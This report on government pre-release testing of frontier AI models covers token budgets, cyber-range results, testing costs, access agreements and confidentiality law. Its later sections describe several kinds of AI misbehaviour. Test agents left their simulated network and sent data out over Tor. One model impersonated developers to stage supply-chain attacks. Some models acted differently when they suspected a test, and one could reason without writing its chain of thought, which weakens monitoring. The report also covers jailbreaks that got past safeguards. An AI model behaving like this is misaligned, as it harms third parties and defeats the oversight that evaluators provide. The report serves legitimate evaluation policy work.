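The effect of a larger token budget varies widely by subject. McFadyen and colleagues ran six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, with larger budgets than usual. The extra tokens raised scores by an average of about 12 percentage points on both FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions. They added less than two points on two software engineering benchmarks, where the usual budgets were already large, and almost nothing on a medical benchmark. Results differed widely between models, and the mathematics test had only 12 problems.

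UK AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. A model advising on a laboratory procedure gets no such feedback, so biology tests may benefit less from extra computing than from more of specialists' time.

Telling a model whether its answers are correct can also raise its score. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly. On Humanity's Last Exam, the extra submissions added 25 points when models were told whether each answer was correct and 9 points when they weren't. A test should therefore give a model about as much feedback as it would get in the misuse that worries the government. A hacker's agent can usually tell when it has broken into a machine, so feedback is realistic there, but a person asking a model for dangerous knowledge may have no way to tell whether an answer is right.

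### UK AISI's simulated network attacks

The clearest example of a budget deciding the result comes from The Last Ones, a cyber range (a simulated computer network) that UK AISI built for testing attacks. It has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over completely. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it, and gives recent models up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

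In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model was the first to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. It could not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems there, so the result is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial ones.

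UK AISI then received a newer checkpoint of the same model. In results UK AISI published in May, this checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

No model that UK AISI tested finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. If testers had stopped every attempt at 10 million tokens, they would have recorded no completions and might have concluded that models could not yet complete the attack.

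It is harder to say whether 100 million tokens is enough. The first version of Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit, so its 3 completions probably understate what it could do. McFadyen and colleagues found that the newer version levelled off before the limit, when the average number of steps it completed was high but short of the full task. More tokens would probably have helped that version less, at least with the same tools. UK AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model still reaches harder tasks as its budget grows.

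More time and computing cannot make the cyber range realistic, because its simulated networks have no active defenders and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but did not know whether it could attack well-defended ones.

### What ten attempts can establish

Ten attempts leave a lot of room for chance. The Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate which true success rates are compatible with a small number of results. For a success rate *p* in *n* attempts, with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are:

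[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 3 successes in 10 this gives 0.356 ± 0.248, or about 11% to 60%. For 6 in 10 it gives 0.572 ± 0.260, or about 31% to 83%.

The two ranges overlap widely, but the versions could still differ, so a direct comparison is useful. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a p-value of 0.37. If the two versions were equally able, chance would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time. Testers would need about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 60%.

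Other evidence suggests the newer version was better, including its success on Cooling Tower. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes the early version as very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability and the later one as much stronger, although that judgement draws partly on UK AISI's own tests. The ten attempts alone cannot show how large the improvement was.

The exact success rate may not matter much to a government deciding whether to worry. The model completed the attack three times, so it is capable of it, and an attacker can try again after a failure. Even at 11%, the bottom of the range, ten independent tries would give a 69% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.89^10), if the failures did not alert anyone.

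Small samples are more of a problem when a model fails every time. Zero successes in ten attempts is still compatible with a true success rate of up to 28%.

Repeated attempts can also make a model look more capable than it is. *The Capability Frontier*, an analysis of 21 language models on 16 benchmarks, corrects both for relying on single runs, which understates ability, and for picking the best of several noisy runs, which overstates it. Overstatement is a serious problem on multiple-choice questions, where a model can guess correctly, but less so on a 32-step attack, which no model is likely to finish by luck. Reporting every attempt, as UK AISI did with its 3 of 10, lets readers judge for themselves.

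### What the attempts cost

Ten attempts at 100 million tokens each come to 1 billion tokens. The cost depends on how many of those the model reads (input) and how many it writes (output), because an output token costs five times as much as an input token. An agent rereads much of its history at each step, so most of its tokens are input.

The estimates below rest on these assumptions:

- every attempt uses its whole budget
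- 95% of the tokens are input and 5% are output
- the testers pay list prices for newer models than the one UK AISI tested
- in the last column, 900 million of the 950 million input tokens come from a cache, which stores text the model has already read and supplies it again cheaply.

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives starting prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Anthropic charges $10 and $50 for the older Mythos 5.1, plus $12.50 per million tokens to write to a five-minute cache and $0.25 to read from it.

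| Ten attempts, 1 billion tokens | Mythos 5.2, no cache | Mythos 5.1, no cache | Mythos 5.1, with cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary input | 950M × $8 = $7,600 | 950M × $10 = $9,500 | none |
| Cache writes | none | none | 50M × $12.50 = $625 |
| Cache reads | none | none | 900M × $0.25 = $225 |
| Output | 50M × $40 = $2,000 | 50M × $50 = $2,500 | 50M × $50 = $2,500 |
| Total | $9,600 | $12,000 | $3,350 |

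A single attempt would therefore cost between $335 and $1,200. If output made up 20% of the tokens, the first total would rise to $14,400. The actual bills may be lower, because an attempt that succeeds early doesn't use its whole budget. In its March tests with a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per attempt on average and less than $60 for the most expensive one, but those tests used older models and shorter tasks.

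Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At the Mythos 5.2 price without a cache, each success would cost $3,200 if 3 in 10 attempts succeeded and $1,600 if 6 in 10 did. A human expert would need 20 hours, so this works out to $160 or $80 per hour of expert work.

This comparison with human labour helps show whether an expensive test result points to a practical threat. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons for rising costs. Models are taking on longer tasks, which would also cost more if people did them, and they may be using more computing relative to the human cost of the same task. An attack may still be cheap if its cost has risen because the task is longer, but a rise relative to human cost could make it too expensive to be worth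 trying, at least until prices fall.

Longer tasks will make testing more expensive. UK AISI compared its own tasks with METR's and found that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on a one-hour task and billions on a week-long task. Ten attempts using 2 billion tokens each would cost $192,000 at the Mythos 5.2 price without caching. UK AISI is looking for ways to predict the results of such long runs from cheaper ones.

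### The same effect in mathematics

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, provides a second, more clearly documented example. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test built on 68 important unsolved problems associated with Paul Erdős, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose. A model had to write each proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs, so a lucky guess could not count as a solution.

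Each of five models had one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, for $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and different agent set-ups, and the model solved 5 problems across all attempts.

The successful attempts on the three additional problems cost from $363 to $1,384, so the original $300 limit would have cut them all off. Repetition also mattered, since two of those problems took three attempts to produce one solution. Epoch AI also changed the agent's set-up between attempts, so the results cannot show how much of the improvement came from higher spending alone.

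The benchmark run cost about $20,000. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, which is 11 times as much, and produced two and a half times as many solutions. Most of the other problems had two to five attempts each, none of them successful.

A failure on a fixed budget may prove little. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, many of them through a single release of proofs by OpenAI. The 17 include problems that GPT-6 Astra solved in Epoch AI's own attempts. Epoch AI gives no costs for the solutions found elsewhere, so it is unclear whether they needed more than $300. A government evaluator could record a failure on a task that a developer or an attacker later completes by spending far more.

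### What UK AISI and CAISI can afford

The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, which implies roughly $80 million for UK AISI. Both budgets have to cover salaries and other costs as well as computing.

For CAISI, the $9,600 in the table is about 0.1% of a year's allocation. Comparing two versions properly, with 42 attempts each, would cost about $81,000. Running UK AISI's full set of 71 short hacking tasks, with five attempts each and 50 million tokens per attempt, could use up to 17.75 billion tokens. At the same price, that would cost $170,000, or 1.7% of CAISI's allocation. At UK AISI's March average of $10 per attempt, it would cost only $3,550. CAISI can afford a few large tests at full price, but it would struggle to pay for one on every new model. Joint tests with other governments could spread the cost.

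UK AISI's research gives some idea of how much testing it can do. The main experiment by McFadyen and colleagues covered 398 tasks, with ten attempts per task for each of six models, or 23,880 attempts. Each attempt could use 5 million to 30 million tokens. The six models were already on the market, so the institute could work at its own pace. Before a release, the developer usually controls the machines that run the model, and an evaluator cannot get more time on them just by paying.

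### The computing terms an agreement must settle

According to Brundage and colleagues, developers usually grant access to non-public systems through individual contracts that the public rarely sees, and they can influence the timing and scope of the work. A careful agreement would settle at least the following points:

- Who pays for the tokens. Free use helps a small testing body, but it may also make the evaluator dependent on the developer's goodwill. An unreleased model may have no list price, so a budget in dollars needs an agreed rate. Epoch AI deals with this by recalculating the cost once a price exists.
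- Rate limits, which restrict how much an evaluator can send to the model in a given period. GPT-6 Astra's two benchmark solutions took 15 and 16 hours. Ten attempts of 16 hours would take nearly a week one after another, but less than a day side by side.
- Fine-tuning capacity. If the access includes further training, the evaluators need machines to train the model and then to run the altered copy. They also need enough tokens to repeat their tests on it.
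- Whose machines the work uses. The model may run on the developer's hardware while the simulated network runs on the government's, so the two sides need to agree on who fixes a broken connection and whether the lost time counts.
- A frozen version. The agreement should identify the exact checkpoint and keep it available until the tests end. Epoch AI attributes some of the public confusion about Mythos Preview to people comparing results from two versions under one name.
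- Notice of changes, including changes to safeguards and tools as well as to the model. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend new reviews after major changes.

Of these, rate limits and the frozen version probably affect the result most. An evaluator can sometimes find more money, but it cannot recover days lost to a slow connection or rerun a test on a version that no longer exists.

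### How long testers need, and how long they get

Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. This four-week minimum is close to the 30-day periods in US policy. Evaluators have often had much less time. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4. UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

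According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses in one to three weeks. They usually lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones to the model, build better tools or repeat a test that went wrong. More computing can speed up only part of this work. If an agent keeps failing because of a faulty tool, someone has to notice and repair the fault before another attempt is useful. Under the cost table's assumptions, one full attempt would also leave a record of about 5 million tokens written by the model, far more than a tester could read in a week.

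Developers have reason to prefer a short testing window, because a long one can delay a release, and employees have to supervise the access and answer questions while it lasts. Testers who begin four weeks before release are also more likely to examine a version that differs from the final one. A week of testing still gives the public some assurance, and it may be enough for a minor update to a model that testers already know.

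The Mythos Preview results support that last argument, since a newer checkpoint of the same model finished a range that the earlier one could not. But they also show why testers need time with the final version. A developer could provide an early checkpoint four weeks before release so that evaluators can prepare their tests and tools. It could then freeze the release version for the last week while the evaluators repeat the most important tests. This would still take staff time, but it would delay the release much less than starting a four-week evaluation after the model was finished.

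## What access have governments actually received?

Developers have let government testers examine many models since 2024, but the public knows the terms of only a few of these tests. This information comes from developers' system cards and the institutes' reports. Both have gaps, because developers decide what goes into their cards and the institutes seldom say how many days they had for testing. Most of the recent information is also about British tests. CAISI does not list its evaluations, and the best-documented American tests date from 2024.

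The table covers the main published cases. A dash stands where no clear detail was available.

| Model | Evaluator | Before or after release | Version and safeguards | Time allowed | Results published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded (October 2024) | US and UK institutes | Before | Pre-release version with built-in safeguards | "Limited", length undisclosed | Yes, four weeks after release, without the UK's biology results |
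| OpenAI o1 (December 2024) | US and UK institutes | Before | Early version without all its safeguards | "Limited", length undisclosed | Yes, 13 days after release, without the UK's biology results |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | UK AISI | Disputed | — | — | — |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (2025) | CAISI and UK AISI | At least partly before | Successive versions of the safety classifiers | — | Summary by Anthropic |
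| GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent (2025) | UK AISI on biology, CAISI on agent security | At least partly before | Helpful-only versions for the biology work | — | Summary by OpenAI |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | UK AISI | Before | Chain of thought visible | Less than a week | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | UK AISI | Before | Pre-release snapshot, chain of thought visible | — | Yes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | UK AISI | — | Two successive checkpoints | — | Yes |
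| GPT-5.5 (2026) | UK AISI | — | Public safeguards on for the safeguard test | About six hours for the safeguard test | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | UK AISI | — | Cyber classifiers off, live internet access | — | Yes, after an incident |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | UK AISI | Before | Cyber classifiers off, chain of thought visible | "Limited", length undisclosed | Partly on release day, more 25 days later |

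### The joint tests of 2024

The American and British institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October 2024. According to their joint report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), staff first tried their tests on a small set of tasks and checked the results for faults that might be limiting the model's performance. They adjusted the prompts and the software around the model, then ran the full set. Each institute ran its own tests, and both shared their first findings with Anthropic before the release.

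The model's abilities were mostly close to those of its rivals. For example, it solved 32.5% of the US institute's 40 hacking challenges, while the best comparison model solved 35%. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that publicly known jailbreaks got past the model's safeguards in most of the American tests and that the British testers could get past them routinely, which NIST said was consistent with research on other AI systems. NIST's summary mentions no change to the release, and Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* mentions the joint testing only briefly.

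For their second joint test, of OpenAI's o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) first received an early version that lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public one and had trouble using software tools and formatting its output. The testers added ways for it to recover from errors, ran the full set of tests, found more problems and ran everything again. They warned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher. They did not test safeguards this time.

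In the o1 test, specialists from the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency read records of the model's hacking attempts. They commented on how realistic the tasks were and what the model's performance might mean for real attacks. Experts from the health and homeland security departments helped with biology, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

The published results for o1 contain an unexplained discrepancy. On the British institute's "cybersecurity apprentice" challenges, the full report gives o1 a success rate of 46%, level with the best comparison model. NIST's summary gives it 36%, the figure NIST had published for Claude a month earlier, so it may be a copying error. Someone who read only the summary would conclude that o1 was worse than its rivals at these tasks.

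In both reports, the institutes warned readers not to treat the results as a judgement on whether a model was safe or suitable for release. They had spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so they may have understated what the models could do. The British institute withheld its biology findings both times. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) mentions the joint test but leaves out the results, so the public saw none of them until after the release.

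### The safeguard work of 2025

In 2025 the two governments worked with Anthropic and OpenAI on a narrower question, which was whether the companies' safeguards could withstand skilled attackers. The testers received much more than an ordinary account. Whittaker, in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, summarises the companies' accounts for the law firm Burges Salmon. The extra access included:

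- successive versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that check what goes into and comes out of its models
- helpful-only versions of OpenAI's models
- the written reasoning of the AI monitor that OpenAI uses to spot dangerous biology requests
- classifier signals in real time
- internal documents, non-public tools and details of how the safeguards worked.

Testers who have several versions of a filter can check whether a repair works before the public depends on it. This access is mostly black-box, with a lot of added information. In summarising the companies' accounts, Whittaker does not mention access to weights or activations.

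At Anthropic, the testers found several types of weakness in the classifiers protecting Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic improved individual filters, changed the design of the system, and used the findings in its monitoring and its incident response plans.

CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks online for its users. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have taken over a user's session and impersonated the user. The testers' attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. UK AISI separately examined the biology safeguards on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent and found more than a dozen weaknesses. In response, OpenAI changed the products and how it trains its classifiers and enforces its usage policies.

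These are the clearest published examples of government testing improving a product. Most of the detail comes from the companies, which had reason to present the work as a success. NIST confirmed only in general terms that the companies had made security improvements as a result. The accounts also omit how well the safeguards held up after the repairs, which government officials who might use this evidence would want to know.

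UK AISI also tested how models behave when nobody is trying to misuse them. In November 2025, it published findings on Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. The related research also covered GPT-5, but the testers could read the full chain of thought only for the Anthropic models, so they had less evidence for interpreting GPT-5's behaviour.

### UK AISI's tests in 2026

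Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and AISI published its evaluation of the model's cyber capabilities the same month. AISI later received access to a newer checkpoint, which was valuable because results from the first version alone would have been out of date within weeks.

The institute's evaluation of GPT-5.5, which Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* summarises, also covered the safeguards on the public version. DigitalToday reports that the testers needed about six hours to find a way past them that worked for every malicious request they had prepared. OpenAI issued a patch, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from confirming that it worked.

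By the summer of 2026, UK AISI could switch off developers' cyber classifiers in its tests, which it described as an arrangement for a trusted testing partner. It also gave models access to the open internet because it wanted to measure what a capable attacker could do. On 28 July its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An AI agent had gone beyond the simulated network it was supposed to attack.

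According to OpenAI, agents running on its GPT-5.6 Sol model took two unauthorised actions in these tests. The institute had told the agents which networks they could attack but not how they could use the internet, and it said this omission may have contributed. The institute also investigated an unauthorised attack by Anthropic's Mythos 5. Testers had received the realistic conditions they asked for but had not contained the models well enough.

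In the next major test, UK AISI examined whether GPT-6 Astra would attack real software suppliers if it got stuck on a hacking exercise. This would be a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that the target relies on instead of attacking the target directly. Other AI models simulated the internet and the suppliers for the entire test, so nothing Astra did could cause real harm.

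OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes the institute's findings. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs. It sometimes created false identities or made useful contributions to a project first, so that the project's developers would trust it. When the instructions ruled out internet access more clearly, it behaved this way in 2 of 500 runs.

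UK AISI published its own account on 28 September, 25 days after the release. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the institute had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers. It puts the rate of completed attacks at 29.2% for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures probably differ from the system card's because the set-ups or ways of counting were different.

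OpenAI's own tests gave the opposite result. In one, the company gave models very hard hacking problems and planted a tempting target outside the permitted area. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked it in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI concluded that Astra was better at staying within its limits. Both results can be correct, since a model may behave well in one situation and badly in another. But OpenAI's tests alone would have been more reassuring, which is a good argument for letting a government design its own.

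UK AISI was cautious about its result because Astra often suspected that it was in a simulation and might behave differently if it believed the targets were real. The institute was still running experiments on this when the system card came out.

UK AISI also examined how easily people could monitor Astra by reading its chain of thought. It found that, without writing any reasoning, Astra could solve about half of the mathematics problems that would take a person about 31 minutes. GPT-5.6 Sol reached that success rate only on problems that would take a person under 4 minutes. Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI has no current plans to offer a mode without reasoning, so the testers probably had a setting that customers do not.

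The institute did not have time to complete its tests of whether Astra could escape monitoring while working as an agent. Apollo Research had three days with the model, and fast access with a visible chain of thought on only two of them. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, meaning whether it reliably acts as its developers intend. It cited the short testing period and Astra's frequent remarks about being tested.

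### When access came late or not at all

In February 2024 the British institute announced that it had begun testing advanced models before release. Two months later, Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only leading developer to have given it anything close to early access. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not, although all three had joined the Bletchley session in November 2023. The accounts are compatible because the institute had not said whose models it was testing.

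Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to put into practice. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that companies could not go through separate procedures in every country and that Meta's main relationship was with the US institute.

Clark's difficulty did not last long. In June 2024 Anthropic announced that the British institute had tested a near-final version of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Clegg's objection is more serious, since a developer could lose weeks if a dozen governments tested its model one after another. The joint tests later that year partly addressed this because two governments worked at the same time. But Meta, which preferred to work with the US institute, still had no agreement with it by June 2026.

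The public did not always learn much even from completed tests. Longterm Wiki describes an early British evaluation that identified five models only by colours, such as Red and Purple. Readers could compare the results without knowing which company needed to improve its safeguards. Anonymity may have made developers more willing to take part when the institute had little to offer them.

The dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was more public. Google released the model in March 2025 with an "experimental" label and published a short model card about three weeks later. In August, Time magazine reported on an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking commitments it had made at the 2024 Seoul AI summit, including one to explain what part governments and other outsiders played in testing. Critics also objected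 that UK AISI appeared to have received the model only after the March launch.

Google DeepMind replied that it was honouring its commitments. It said Gemini 2.5, like its other models, had gone through rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other outside testers. This answers the charge that nobody outside the company had tested the model, but leaves open whether UK AISI had access before the public did.

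Google had earlier explained the missing model card by saying the model was labeled experimental. The same reasoning could apply to government access. If an experimental version doesn't count as a release, a developer can make a model publicly available, give it to the government a few weeks later and still describe the test as pre-deployment. An access agreement could prevent this by defining release as the first time people outside the company and its chosen testers can use the model.

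### Has testing ever changed a release?

None of these published cases shows a government test delaying or stopping a release, or leading a developer to remove a capability from a model. There is much stronger evidence that testing leads to better safeguards. A developer may describe either effect as acting on the testers' findings, so the two are easy to confuse.

The Claude 3.5 Sonnet test was an early opportunity for a finding to affect a release. Anthropic heard before the launch that known jailbreaks got past the safeguards, and released the model anyway. That may have been reasonable, since the testers had found no exceptional abilities in most areas and competing models had similar weaknesses. The 2025 work did lead to repairs, but there is no sign that Anthropic or OpenAI postponed a product while making them. OpenAI issued a patch for GPT-5.5, but the institute was unable to complete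 its final check.

GPT-6 Astra is a harder case because OpenAI did make large changes before releasing it. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety policy. It increased its testing of safeguards and tightened security. OpenAI later said that preparing the model for release had required stronger protections against misuse and unauthorised actions. But the company attributed the August decision to its own preliminary evaluations. The British findings may have influenced the final safeguards, although OpenAI did not credit them in its announcements. The company released Astra with the institute's unfavourable results in the system card.

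The suspension of Fable 5 is not an example either, because the US government acted after the release and used export-control law.

Government testing may have delayed some releases without the public knowing. Developers rarely announce a release date far in advance, so a company could postpone a launch by a week without anyone outside noticing. The institutes give their first findings in private, and a developer may prefer to present a delay as its own decision. The US government says nothing publicly about most of its evaluations, which makes a case harder to find. Even so, companies have publicised flaws that government testers found and the companies then fixed. If testing had often changed release dates, at least one company would probably have said so by now.

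The institutes cannot order a delay, so the developer decides whether their findings change the release date. Outsiders could judge how often this happens if developers published when testers reported a serious problem, the release date planned at that time, and the actual release date.

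## What must be kept secret, and what may evaluators publish?

Outsiders cannot tell how often government tests change a release, because developers and testers keep many of the findings private. Some of this secrecy is justified. If a model's weights leaked, the developer would lose its main asset, and published instructions for bypassing the safeguards would help criminals. But these reasons apply only to particular information, often for a limited time. An agreement that makes everything confidential also hides results that nobody could misuse.

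### Three sets of secrets

The developer's most valuable secret is the model's weights. A leak would harm the public as well as the company, because anyone who obtained the weights could remove the safeguards. The public needs them to stay secret until freely available models can do the same dangerous things, which could take years. Launch plans are sensitive only until the launch, and training methods lose their value as competitors discover the same techniques or better ones.

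Government evaluators must keep their test questions secret. If the questions leak, they can end up in a model's training data, by accident or because a developer wants a better score. The model then does well because it was trained on the answers, and the evaluators may not notice. Evaluators can safely publish questions they no longer use, unless the content is itself dangerous.

Under Executive Order 14409, US agencies also use a classified process to measure cyber capabilities and set the threshold for a covered frontier model. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, criticises the order but acknowledges that classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. A secret threshold also makes it harder for a developer to adjust a model to score just below it. But developers may not know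 until late in a model's development whether it will be covered.

Neither the developer nor the government should publish findings that are dangerous whoever holds them, such as the exact wording of a jailbreak or a corrected procedure for growing a virus. A software flaw stops being dangerous once users have the fix. A jailbreak may stay useful to criminals for longer, because similar wording can work on other models, and a biological procedure may be dangerous indefinitely.

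| Information | Who a leak would harm | How long it needs protection |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer, and the public if thieves remove the safeguards | Until freely available models are equally capable, and longer for commercial reasons |
| Training methods | The developer | Until competitors have equivalent methods |
| Launch plans | The developer and its partners | Until the launch |
| Test questions | The government, and anyone who relies on its results | Until testers stop using them |
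| Classified thresholds | The government and the networks it defends | Until a new benchmark replaces the old one |
| Jailbreaks and software exploits | Users and the public | Until a repair works and users have it |
| Biological and chemical procedures | The public | Possibly forever |

Evaluators can often separate a result from the details behind it. An attacker learns little from knowing that a model completed a simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, but might learn a lot from the full record of a successful one.

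### What the law protects

The simplest legal tool is a nondisclosure agreement, in which the evaluator promises not to reveal what it learns. It binds only those who sign it, and compensation for a breach cannot make leaked weights secret again. A government agency also cannot promise to ignore laws that require disclosure. In the United States, for example, an agency cannot use the exemptions in freedom-of-information law to withhold information from Congress.

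A US cooperative research and development agreement offers a developer more protection. The law governing these agreements bars the government laboratory from disclosing trade secrets received from its partner. It also lets the laboratory protect results for up to five years if they would have counted as confidential commercial information had the partner supplied them. This is useful for model tests because the government produces the results itself, and other laws protect such results less clearly. It is not publicly known whether CAISI's agreements with developers contain similar terms.

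The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose business secrets they learn at work, unless another law authorises the disclosure. The penalties include up to a year in prison and dismissal. The Act does not cover most contractors, so an agreement needs separate terms for outside specialists. The Supreme Court decided in 1979 that companies cannot sue under the Act, although they can ask a court to review an agency's decision to release their information.

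Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can ask a federal agency for its records. Exemption 4 lets the agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information that it obtained from someone outside the government. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that a company does not have to show that disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm. The exemption applies at least where the company normally keeps the information private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

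A developer's training documents would probably meet that test. A score that CAISI measured fits less well, because the agency created it rather than obtaining it from the developer. A report containing the score might still reveal information the developer shared in confidence, but the agency must release any parts it can reasonably separate from the exempt material.

British law has a similar gap. UK AISI is part of a government department, so the Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to it. Section 41 protects information that a public body received in confidence from someone else. This would cover a developer's documents more easily than the institute's own measurements. Section 43 covers trade secrets and information whose release would be likely to harm commercial interests, but officials must weigh that harm against the public interest in disclosure. Other exemptions cover national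 security.

Britain has no general equivalent of the US Trade Secrets Act. The Official Secrets Act 1989 mainly concerns security, defence, international relations and crime. The National Security Act 2023 makes unauthorised disclosure of trade secrets an offence when it is done for a foreign power. After an ordinary leak, a developer would rely mostly on a civil claim for breach of confidence. EU officials have duties of confidentiality under the AI Act.

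### The protections in Executive Order 14409

Section 3(b)(ii) of the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) makes the government's access to covered models subject to "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection, use ...".

The confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements would limit who learns about a model and what they may pass on. Cybersecurity rules would protect the computers that hold the model or the results, while insider-risk rules would guard against employees who might steal or sell either. Intellectual property rules would protect the developer's designs and techniques. Limits on use may matter most to some developers, since an intelligence agency could keep a model secret and still use it in its own operations.

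The order leaves all of these protections to be defined in the voluntary framework, which the government has not published. Under section 5(c), the order creates no rights enforceable against the United States, so a developer whose secrets leaked would need a separate agreement or another law to support a claim. The order allows agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but does not require them to tell the public anything.

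### The clauses that decide what the public learns

A developer usually wants to read a report before the evaluator publishes it. This is reasonable if the review has a fixed deadline and the developer may only correct errors and point out trade secrets or hazardous details. If the review has no deadline, or the evaluator needs the developer's approval, the developer can block publication.

An evaluator that has signed a broad nondisclosure agreement needs an explicit right to publish, and that right should cover unfavourable results. Suppose an evaluator finds serious faults in four out of ten models, and the developers allow it to publish only the other six reports. Every published report could be accurate, but readers would get a false picture of the industry. The evaluator should at least be free to disclose that it tested a model and isn't allowed to publish the results.

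Publication may have to wait while the developer repairs a flaw. Security researchers commonly give software companies 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. An access agreement could set a similar limit so that the developer can't delay publication by delaying the repair. The agreement should also cover repairs that the evaluator cannot confirm, such as OpenAI's patch for GPT-5.5. If a flaw has no complete repair, the evaluator can still report that it exists and leave out how to exploit it.

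Developers may also want to use a government test in their marketing. Customers could take this as official approval, an impression the American and British institutes tried to prevent with their disclaimers in 2024. Google DeepMind mentioned UK AISI's checks when it answered parliamentarians' criticism over Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the public had little information about what those checks had shown. An agreement could require the developer to state which version the government tested, and could let the evaluator correct a misleading claim.

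Sharing results with other agencies can improve a test, but those agencies have their own interests. The National Security Agency may want to use an unrepaired software flaw for spying. The Commerce Department, which contains CAISI, used export controls to restrict Anthropic's models in June 2026. A developer may be less open with testers if the testers' department can use their findings to stop sales. The agreement can list the agencies that receive results and specify whether they may use them for enforcement. It should also specify whether the evaluator can still publish a finding after sharing it, because an intelligence agency may want to classify it.

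### The unpublished US framework

The US government finished its voluntary framework by the order's deadline of 1 August 2026. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported two days later that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. Officials briefed invited companies on 4 August. According to people familiar with the meeting, cited in Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, the officials said they would not publish the framework but would hold a public event to promote it.

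OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already commented on a draft, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian article relaying Axios's reporting. Open-source developers were largely absent from the preview. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that this benefits established companies. A developer that missed the briefing would have to decide, without knowing the terms, whether to submit a model. This is a serious problem for a voluntary scheme, and some people in the industry told Semafor that such companies might stay out.

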